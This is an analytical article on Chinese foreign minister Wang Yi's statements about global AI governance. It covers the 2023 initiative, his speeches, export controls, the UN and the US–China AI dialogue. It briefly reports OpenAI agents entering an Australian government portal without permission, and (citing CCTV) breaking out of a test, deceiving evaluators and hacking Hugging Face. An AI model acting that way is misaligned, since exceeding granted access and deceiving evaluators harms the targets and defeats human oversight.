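# Wang Yi's statements of China's position on global AI governance

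## Wang Yi's role and the AI initiative he speaks for

Wang Yi is China's foreign minister and the most senior Chinese diplomat who regularly speaks about how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Global AI governance loosely refers to the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage a technology that crosses their borders. It covers who may build and sell AI, how developers should test it, what armies may do with it, and where governments should settle such questions. China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short text that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. Wang presents the initiative abroad and applies it to new cases, and foreign governments listen to him because of the posts he holds.

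### His offices, and who decides

Wang Yi is China's foreign minister, director of the Office of the Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, and a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, according to the foreign ministry's official biography, *Wang Yi*. He was already on the Political Bureau, which consists of the Party's top two dozen leaders, when Xinhua published *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* in October 2022. According to the Wikipedia entry *Wang Yi*, he was foreign minister from March 2013 to December 2022, became director of the Office on 1 January 2023, and returned as foreign minister on 25 July 2023 after his successor, Qin Gang, had disappeared from public view. He kept the Office post, which Catterall (2023) described at the time as the more senior of the two.

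Wang does most of his visible work at the foreign ministry. The ministry's *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* lists duties that include China's business at the United Nations, arms-control negotiations, treaties, press information about important diplomatic meetings and the translation of diplomatic documents. As minister, Wang can therefore speak for China in New York, negotiate with another foreign minister, and oversee the officials who write up their talks. The ministry also advises the Party leadership, but Asia Society's *Foreign Affairs* (2024), a guide to the Chinese system, describes it as more an implementer of policy than a designer.

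Running the Office gives Wang more reach than a foreign minister alone would have. The Office is the staff of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party body in which Xi settles foreign policy with the ministers of defence, commerce and state security, among others. It carries out the Commission's decisions, coordinates the departments that must act on them, and makes its own proposals. This matters for AI because the commerce ministry handles export rules and the defence ministry handles military exchanges. Sun (2022), writing when Wang's predecessor Yang Jiechi ran the Office, called its director the top foreign-affairs adviser to Xi, the Party's General Secretary. Cunningham (2025), in *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges*, places the foreign minister below the director of the Office, though Wang currently holds both posts. Wang's rank also comes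 from his seat on the Political Bureau. Every director since 2018 has had one, and Cunningham thinks this is the simplest way for the Party to keep its diplomats in line with its decisions.

The AI policy is not Wang's own. Under Article 5 of China's Law on Foreign Relations, which took effect on 1 July 2023, the Communist Party leads all foreign relations (English version: Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Under Article 9, a "central leading body for foreign affairs" makes policy and supervises how others carry it out, while Article 14 leaves the ministry to conduct foreign affairs. Cheung (2023), in *China's new Foreign Relations Law*, explains that "central" in Chinese political vocabulary means a Party body, while "national" means a government one. Xi heads the Commission, and Asia Society's guide describes him as the key decision maker.

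Wang can advise, coordinate, choose what to stress to each audience, and extend an established position to cover a new question. Outsiders cannot judge how often his advice becomes China's position, since the Commission seldom publicises its meetings. In public he defers to President Xi. On 2 November 2026 he told Ali Bagheri Kani, deputy secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that China would follow Xi's "initiatives and propositions" on the Middle East, according to People's Daily's *China's top diplomat meets deputy secretary of Iran SNSC* (2026).

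### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) summarised it the same day under the headings of development, security and governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also published it that day, according to Digital Policy Alert. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General. The covering letter, United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), says that Xi announced it.

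The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The proposals are suggestions, usually worded with "should", and include no deadlines, funding or penalties. On development, the initiative calls for AI to serve human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. It also calls for countries to share their knowledge of AI and release the technology on open-source terms, so that anyone may use and adapt it.

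The safety proposals are more specific. China wants a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with different handling for different tiers and categories. It also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" by building systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Other proposals deal with privacy, discrimination in data and algorithms, ethical review, and using AI to prevent AI risks. The Global AI Governance Initiative does not define a risk level, set a threshold at which a system becomes too dangerous, or name anyone to do the testing.

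The 2023 initiative has one sentence on military use, which says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. This rules out very little, since the text bans no weapon, sets no rule about who decides to fire, and doesn't mention nuclear command. Its demand for human control appears in the proposal on testing and applies to research and development bodies. A white paper of June 2026, the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), went further, proposing that weapon systems remain under human control at all times and that countries prevent an AI arms race. Citing the 2023 text as a Chinese pledge of human control over weapons attributes this later position to the earlier document. Wang has also extended the call for human control from developers to governments. In October 2026 he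 told two American visitors that China and the United States had a joint responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The proposal on equal rights, the most political of the eleven, would give every state the same right to build and use AI, regardless of its size, strength or social system. China therefore opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The proposal names no country, but American limits on the sale of advanced chips are the obvious target. Cheung notes that Beijing uses similar terms, including "unilateralism" and "hegemonism", for Western restrictions on selling it advanced technology.

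Under a separate proposal on sovereignty, suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems". Many governments could agree to this, but it particularly suits a government that wants to decide for itself what its citizens may read.

China supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The initiative does not specify the institution's powers or budget, or whether it could carry out inspections. It also calls for decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", two conditions that seem unlikely to produce a strong inspectorate.

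The same closing passage includes a call to help developing countries. Chinese officials have developed a set of terms for discussing this aim, many of which appear in a July 2025 speech by a vice foreign minister, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). The *AI divide* is the gap between countries that can develop and use advanced AI and those that cannot. *Capacity-building*, the proposed remedy, means helping countries acquire the infrastructure, skills, data and rules they need to use and govern AI. The *Global South* means the developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, that China addresses as a group and counts itself among. *UN-centred governance* is the position that states should make AI rules within the United Nations, where every state takes part; Ma called the UN the "main channel".

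China's place in this scheme is a little awkward, because it is on the richer side of the AI divide it offers to close. In the 2026 white paper, its government promises that China will always belong to the Global South. Yet Ma cited China's "first mover advantage" in AI when he explained why a new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) might have its headquarters in Shanghai.

### An earlier initiative and a later one

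Wang once launched a technology initiative himself. On 8 September 2020, he proposed the Global Initiative on Data Security in a speech to an international seminar. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official account, *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020). The initiative's eight points included open supply chains, no mass surveillance of other states, no forcing of companies to store foreign data in their home country, and no backdoors in products. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports in *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022) that many people saw it as a reply to the Clean Network, a Trump administration programme to keep Chinese technology out of internet infrastructure.

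DigiChina also found that the initiative had little detail and that Chinese leaders filled it in to suit their audience. In November 2020, Xi spoke to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mostly autocratic group with a strong interest in security, about a secure and orderly cyberspace. Eleven days later, he spoke to the G20 group of large economies about the digital economy. Promotion of the initiative slowed markedly in 2021.

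Like the 2020 initiative, the Global AI Governance Initiative combines broad principles, a protest against exclusion from supply chains, and a call for rules that all states make together. Its emphasis is also likely to shift with the audience. The president announced it in 2023, whereas the foreign minister had announced the earlier one.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is easily confused with the later Global Governance Initiative, which concerns the reform of international institutions in general. Xi proposed the later initiative on 1 September 2025, at an enlarged Shanghai Cooperation Organization meeting in Tianjin, according to Xinhua's *Xi proposes Global Governance Initiative at largest-ever SCO summit* (2025). The five "core concepts" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) are sovereign equality, the international rule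 of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. The paper lists AI as a priority area alongside finance, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space, but has no rules for testing or controlling AI systems. Wang presented the June 2026 white paper on this broader proposal at a press conference, according to China SCIO's *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026). The white paper mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative separately, as one of China's contributions.

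Chinese officials do connect the two initiatives. In late September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that the Global Governance Initiative was of great significance for AI, and on that basis called for all countries to have an equal part in AI decisions and benefits (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). When a Chinese official credits Xi's "initiative" in a passage on AI, it is therefore worth checking which document he means.

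### Reading speeches, readouts and actions

Because Wang has little freedom to depart from the official line, his speeches are good evidence of what that line is on the day he speaks, but poor evidence of what officials argued about beforehand or what China would concede in a negotiation. Changes of wording deserve attention because a new formula, such as the three principles Wang set out in March 2024, is probably deliberate.

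A *readout* is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and it reliably shows only what that side wants on record. Chinese news reports often work the same way. People's Daily's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a meeting of 13 November, has two paragraphs of Wang's remarks on the relationship between the countries and one from an unnamed American, who thanks China for inviting 100,000 young Americans to visit. The report doesn't mention AI, though someone may have raised it at the meeting. When both governments publish readouts, as they have after some of the US–China talks on AI, a point that appears in both is fairly reliable, while a point in only one may reflect a difference in emphasis or a dispute.

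Translation is a further complication because the ministry writes its own English versions. Its English account of Wang's 2020 speech is softer in two places than DigiChina's translation of the Chinese announcement. In the ministry's version, states should "ask" companies to respect the laws of host countries, where DigiChina has "require". They should also "avoid asking" companies or individuals for data held in another state without that state's permission, where DigiChina has a flat instruction not to access such data directly. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is closer to its English version. But in the Chinese, China "actively" supports the UN discussions (积极支持), where the English has only "support", and the English "gap in AI" is an "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟). A reader using only the English could conclude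 that the language of a divide appeared later than it did.

Votes, treaties and programmes are the best evidence of what China has done, but they also need careful interpretation. A vote for a non-binding resolution commits a government to little. Signing a treaty is a firmer step, but under Article 10 of the Law on Foreign Relations, the national legislature and its standing committee ratify treaties. Article 31 forbids carrying out a treaty in a way that undermines sovereignty, national security or public interests. A training programme's effect on the trainees' countries is harder to find than the number of courses it ran.

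Figures for foreign support are even weaker evidence. CGTN's *Chinese FM Wang Yi calls for strengthening unity, multilateralism* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Wang claimed "clear support" for Xi's global initiatives from more than 140 countries and international organisations. The June 2026 white paper gives a figure of nearly 160 for the Global Governance Initiative. Both counts are China's own, and a government can endorse sovereign equality without changing what it does about AI.

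## What he says in speeches and press conferences

### Three principles and three approaches, 2024

Wang set out three principles for AI on 7 March 2024, at his annual press conference during the session of China's legislature. He told reporters that AI had reached a stage of "explosive growth", so countries should welcome the opportunity but check the brakes before setting off. According to *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), he attributed China's position to the Global AI Governance Initiative and condensed its eleven proposals into the three principles.

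He first said that AI should be a force for good, meaning that it should serve the welfare of all humanity and conform to ethical norms and international law. No government argues the opposite, so this settles little. On safety, he said that people should always control AI and that its interpretability (how well they can understand why a system does what it does) and predictability should keep improving. He also called for plans to assess and control the risks, but didn't specify who should draw them up. On fairness, the last of the three, he called for an international AI institution under the UN, with every country taking part on equal terms and sharing the benefits. This went a little beyond the 2023 text, in which China only supports discussions about creating such an institution.

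That September he spoke in New York at a UN meeting on AI capacity-building, which China hosted with Zambia. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) turned from what AI should be like to how states should govern it. He said they should take a comprehensive and balanced approach, dealing with ethics, safety, standards, capacity-building and institutions together, because a "biased or selective" one would not work. He didn't say whose approach he meant, but he was probably criticising any process in which rich countries discuss AI's dangers among themselves and leave poorer ones to wait for the technology.

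His second approach, "fair and for-all", treats AI as a common asset of humanity. It rules out walls, decoupling, discrimination and the use of AI to maintain hegemony. The third is multilateralism, with all countries taking part in a governance mechanism within the UN framework. Wang added that states which judge only by their own values create division, a remark that could apply to democracies that want to write AI rules among themselves. The official English may soften this passage. In it, Wang calls the UN the "very center of the system and the rules of multilateralism". *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, translates him as saying that the world has only one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core.

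In New York, Wang again spoke of human control, this time describing China's own practice. He said that China was improving its laws to keep AI under human control and building systems that people can monitor and trace, but he no longer mentioned interpretability. He offered to share Chinese methods of testing, certification and regulation, and announced an action plan for developing countries.

### The line in 2025 and 2026

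Wang gave one answer about AI during his ninety-minute press conference on 7 March 2025. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, had asked about technological competition with the United States after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), he placed DeepSeek in a line of achievements that starts with the atomic bomb and said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He promised to share the fruits of innovation and mentioned an open-science initiative with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. He didn't discuss safety, human control or a UN body for AI. Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister’s press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) concluded that, in the event as a whole, Beijing presented itself as a champion of the Global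 South without making clear how it would turn words into action.

A year later, nobody asked Wang about AI at his press conference, and he didn't raise it. He came closest when he accused "a certain country" of pushing economic and technological decoupling, which he compared to putting out a fire with kindling (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2026). His silence on AI isn't good evidence of a change in policy, because journalists choose the subjects at such events, at least formally, and the ministry promoted open-source AI and China's plan for WAICO at another press conference that month.

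Wang raised AI again on 28 May 2026, when he addressed the Group of Friends of Global Governance at UN headquarters. China set up this group of more than sixty countries to support the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's broader proposal of 2025. In *Reform and Improve Global Governance for a Better Future*, Wang (2026) listed nine priorities for reform and put AI rules seventh, after the UN's efficiency, the Security Council, peacekeeping, development, human rights and finance. He asked other governments to take a people-centred approach, use the UN as the "main channel", and act to keep the digital divide from widening. His only other request to them about AI was in a line on its military use.

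Wang said even less about AI at the launch of the white paper on global governance on 17 June. He promised to explore new approaches to safe, inclusive and beneficial AI, China SCIO reported, and invited all parties to join WAICO. A question about AI governance went to Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). In the remarks quoted by RTHK (2026), Wang called for better rules in new fields and named outer space, the polar regions and cyberspace.

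Between 2024 and 2026, Wang called for developing countries to share in AI whenever he discussed it at any length, and put the UN at the centre whenever he discussed world order. He was less consistent on safety. He did not mention human control of AI in any of his four appearances between March 2025 and June 2026, but returned to it in October 2026.

His demand for a new AI institution under the UN also faded. By May 2026 he was asking states to support the UN as the main channel and presenting WAICO as China's own contribution. One possible reason is that the UN already had an AI scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by then, which gave him part of what he wanted. He also stopped using the phrase "small yard, high fence" in 2026, which he hoped would be a "landmark year" in relations with Washington.

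### Whether export controls fail

"Small yard, high fence" is an American phrase that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used for a policy of tightly restricting exports of a limited set of sensitive technologies, such as advanced chips. In March 2024 Wang said the policy was a historic mistake because it cannot block other countries' progress, breaks up supply chains, and weakens humanity's ability to deal with risks.

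Wang's best evidence on progress is DeepSeek, whose success shows that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a competitive model. It does not show whether they slowed the company down, since nobody can observe what it would have built with all the chips it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Wang's slogan that suppression breeds innovation is also awkward for him, because if he meant it literally, the controls would be helping China and he would have little reason to protest.

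Wang's argument defeats the claim that export controls can stop China, but American officials rely on the weaker claim that controls can delay it. When the US Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2022, it argued that advanced chips could help China build weapons, speed up its military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Sullivan had said a month earlier that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies. A delay serves both purposes, even if Chinese firms eventually catch up.

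Wang has a better case on how Washington uses its export controls. In June 2026 an AFP reporter cited reports that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek and a large chip maker to its Entity List, which restricts American sales to listed companies, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The ministry's spokesman Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied this. He accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026*, 2026). If the reports were right, American officials were treating at least some of the controls as something to bargain with, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that security requires them.

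The complaint about supply chains is plausible, since a buyer cut off from one supplier will look for another or build its own. But China is also causing some of the split itself. At its press conference in March 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributed the country's AI boom to "greater self-reliance" in science and technology. Beijing would probably keep pursuing that goal even if the controls ended.

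Wang's third reason, that controls weaken the common response to risk, is the least supported. A ban on selling chips doesn't prevent two governments from warning each other about a dangerous system. In 2024, with export controls and investment restrictions in force, China supported an American-led AI resolution at the UN and the United States supported a Chinese one, as Geopolitechs noted. A defender of Wang could reply that supporting a resolution takes little trust. Joint testing or the exchange of sensitive findings would take more, and a government is less likely to trust another that it believes wants to hold it back. This seems right, but Wang has not pointed to any safety project that the controls prevented.

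### Whether the UN is the right place

Wang bases his argument for UN-centred governance on the equality of states. In March 2025 he said that countries with "stronger arms and bigger fists" should not decide for everyone. A year later, asked whether China and the United States might run world affairs as a "G2", he rejected the idea, noting that the world has more than 190 countries.

AI makes this old argument somewhat stronger, because a system built in one country can do harm in another. In June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government health-insurance statistics portal without permission and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. Australia had no say in how the company tested or contained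 that agent. In *Secretary-General* (2026), a speech given in Shanghai in July, UN chief Guterres agreed with Wang on the principle that all of humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future.

Wang partly accepts critics' objection that the UN is too slow for AI. In March 2026 he said that the UN is "not perfect" but that the world would be worse without it. In May he put its efficiency first among his nine priorities, asking for fewer procedures, documents and meetings, and for members to pay what they owe. The UN's scientific panel has since shown that it can move at a reasonable pace, publishing its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about an incident in July. But the panel only advises, so companies may ignore it.

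Few states host the developers of the most advanced systems, so equal votes for 190 governments do not give them all control over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Wang seems to accept this in practice. In March 2024 he called cooperation between major countries "vital", and in October 2026 he proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua. Such cooperation is compatible with equal voting if the countries with the strongest developers agree on limits and the UN then lets the rest amend and adopt them. Wang has not said whether he intends this sequence, and small states might doubt that it would leave them much to amend.

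Some suspect that China prefers the UN because it has many friends there, and the meeting of May 2026 lends this some support. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026) lists Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Kyrgyzstan, Cuba and Zimbabwe among those attending, and reports that all the participants praised China's proposals. One proposal was to abandon the idea of "human rights above sovereignty", which would suit many governments that want to handle AI at home as they please.

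Yet China's AI resolution of July 2024 had 143 co-sponsors and passed with no votes against it, so Beijing did not need a bloc to outvote anyone. Governments outside China's circle also work through the UN. The European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records the EU and its members helping to prepare the Global Dialogue. Wang's claim to equality is weaker when it comes to the Security Council, where China is one of five states with a veto. He wants a stronger council, and at the June press conference he opposed unilateral moves to bypass it, according to TVB News' *FM Wang Yi underscores importance to defend UN authority* (2026). States have an equal say in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are not binding.

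The most serious obstacle is American opposition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Chinese diplomats can answer that Wang has not asked for such control. He has never proposed inspectors or enforcement powers for his mechanism, and the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for decisions by consensus. That makes the proposal less threatening to the United States, but it also removes much of the reason for having it. Without American participation, UN rules would not cover the companies whose agents worried the scientific panel.

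Wang also has a consistency problem. In March 2026 he called parallel structures outside the UN "unpopular and unsustainable". In July he signed the agreement founding WAICO, which has 29 founding members, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China defends WAICO as a complement to the UN, and Guterres offered it the UN's support, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026).

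### How much of this is Wang's own

Very little of Wang's vocabulary on AI governance is his own. His references to human control come from the 2023 initiative. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the UN the "main channel" in July 2025, ten months before Wang did so in New York. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in May 2026 that AI governance must keep pace with the times (Fu, 2026), and in June Wang said the same of governance in all new fields. Wang's colleagues may have taken "common asset of humanity" from him, since he used it in 2024 and they used it in 2026, but it could just as well come from a shared script.

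Wang's subordinates sometimes take his arguments further. On 23 September 2026 Fu, the envoy of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs at the Security Council, defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and suppliers. He argued that exclusive "small circles" that force states to pick sides will divide technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, and so endanger global security. This expands Wang's claim about supply chains and risk by adding a mechanism that engineers could check. Fu also called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for action against terrorists and criminal gangs who misuse AI.

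The way Wang presents China's position seems to be his own, though a speechwriter may have come up with it. Examples include the image of brakes, the three short principles, and the use of the mythological hero Nezha soaring into the heavens to represent Chinese science.

### Loss of control and other extreme risks

Wang is vague about the worst dangers. He mentions "various kinds of risks", misuse and human control, but in these speeches and press conferences he never describes an AI system escaping its operators, helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. He also does not explain what human control would require, such as who must be able to shut a system down or how a developer would prove that it can do so.

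Wang's ministry is only slightly more forthcoming than he is. On 15 September 2026, after American technology executives had called for slower AI development, a reporter asked how China judged the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Foreign Ministry, answered that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology, and that a few countries or companies could not find an effective solution alone. He pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which was published the day before and updates the country's classification of AI risks, but he didn't mention biological weapons.

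Other people in China speak more plainly than Wang about AI's risks. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a meeting in Washington in April at which the institute's dean, Xue Lan, joined American scholars in warning of potential existential risks. In September CCTV News reported in detail how OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test in July, deceived their evaluators and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction at any step. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, said on the programme that demands for human control had become more concrete at the UN this year because investigators now had real cases to study. A general taboo on the subject therefore cannot explain Wang's caution. When he returned to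 human control in October, a month after the panel's brief, he spoke of guarding against risks but, in Xinhua's account, named none.

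## What the records of talks with the United States show, including on military AI

Official US–China talks on AI date from the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco. Wang negotiated the first steps himself. By 2026 the presidents and their trade officials had taken over much of the work, and Wang mostly explained the results.

### Three meetings in 2024

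Wang met Jake Sullivan in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. An unnamed official said on a press call hosted by the White House that it was their fourth meeting in a low-profile channel for managing tensions, and that they talked for more than twelve hours. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) states that the two sides agreed to hold the first meeting of an intergovernmental AI "dialogue mechanism" that spring. Biden's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) states only that the two men "discussed next steps" towards a dialogue in the spring. Both readouts record a plan to meet, but only the Chinese one describes a mechanism, a term that implies more than one meeting.

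The accounts also differ on what the dialogue was for. The American official said that both sides wanted to discuss safety and the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese readout states no purpose for the dialogue and has more on Wang's complaint that Washington overstretches the idea of national security. It also records an agreement, which the American readout leaves out, to keep discussing the boundary between security and ordinary economic activity. The White House official said that argument belonged in economic channels, with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The Americans were assigning AI risk to diplomats and security staff and chips to the economic departments, but this separation didn't last.

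The dialogue met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Wang was not there, but his ministry led the Chinese side and his Party office sent a representative. According to the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, China asked for the UN to play the leading role in governing AI and offered to work with the United States on widely accepted standards. China also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The White House said in a short statement that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Both governments recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

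China seems to have repeated Wang's public position in the talks almost unchanged, although a readout would omit any flexibility its officials showed. Geopolitechs found very limited consensus and no material outcome. Manoj Harjani was more positive in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He noted that the two governments had set low expectations, and thought the precedent mattered more than the content.

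Wang and Sullivan met again in Beijing on 27 and 28 August and agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese press release in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Wang agreed to this despite his objections to the controls. In the same release, he tells Washington to stop suppressing China's economy and technology.

Neither government appears to have announced that the second round took place, and Biden left office less than five months later. Harjani had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The long gap that followed is about the best evidence available for Wang's claim that export controls weaken the common response to risk, but it isn't good evidence, because the change of president explains the gap at least as well.

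### The agreement of September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

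According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators later said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because the presidents had agreed to talk two months before the Shanghai conference.

Chinese and US trade negotiators met in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit, and on the 24th China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI there, under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first under that mechanism, but the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier. The ministry's spokesman did not say what the negotiators had discussed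 about AI.

After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and China expected it "in November". These matching commitments are the best-supported result of any of the talks.

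China calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but here it is Trump's preferred word for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

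The incident channel is so far much vaguer than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel's usefulness depends on these details. A warning as late as the one OpenAI gave Australia, months after its agent's break-in, would help little in a crisis.

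On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued for modest aims in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). They noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and said the two governments needed to talk regularly. The outcome lists that followed are parallel announcements, not a treaty, so they do not really contradict the paper. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the same modesty as a strength, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

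### How Wang described it

Discussing the state visit, Wang told Chinese media that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The promise about misuse is not in the AI passage of either outcome list. The presidents may have made it in conversation, or Wang may have been describing what he thinks the dialogue is for.

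The difference has some substance because misuse is something people do with AI, while an incident channel would also have to cover systems that act without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) also reports that Wang asked the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly.

He returned to the subject on 23 October, when he met John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the guests bring up AI and say that its malicious use is the greatest risk to stability between the two countries. Wang replies that China and the United States, as "first-tier" AI countries, can and should develop and control the technology together. Xinhua's English report opens with Wang's remarks on AI and omits both the guests'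 warning and the phrase "first-tier", so his reply reads as a general statement of principle.

"First-tier" also fits poorly with Wang's position at the UN that all states should have an equal say. It makes sense as a message to Washington, four weeks before the presidents were to meet again. But neither guest was an official, so the meeting is evidence only of what Wang wanted Americans to hear. It doesn't show what China had offered the US government.

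### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more concrete than anything Wang had said in public about the talks. But according to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

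Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account mentions no agreement on AI, no exchange of testing methods and no remark by Trump on the subject. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had warned regulation could hamper innovation. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

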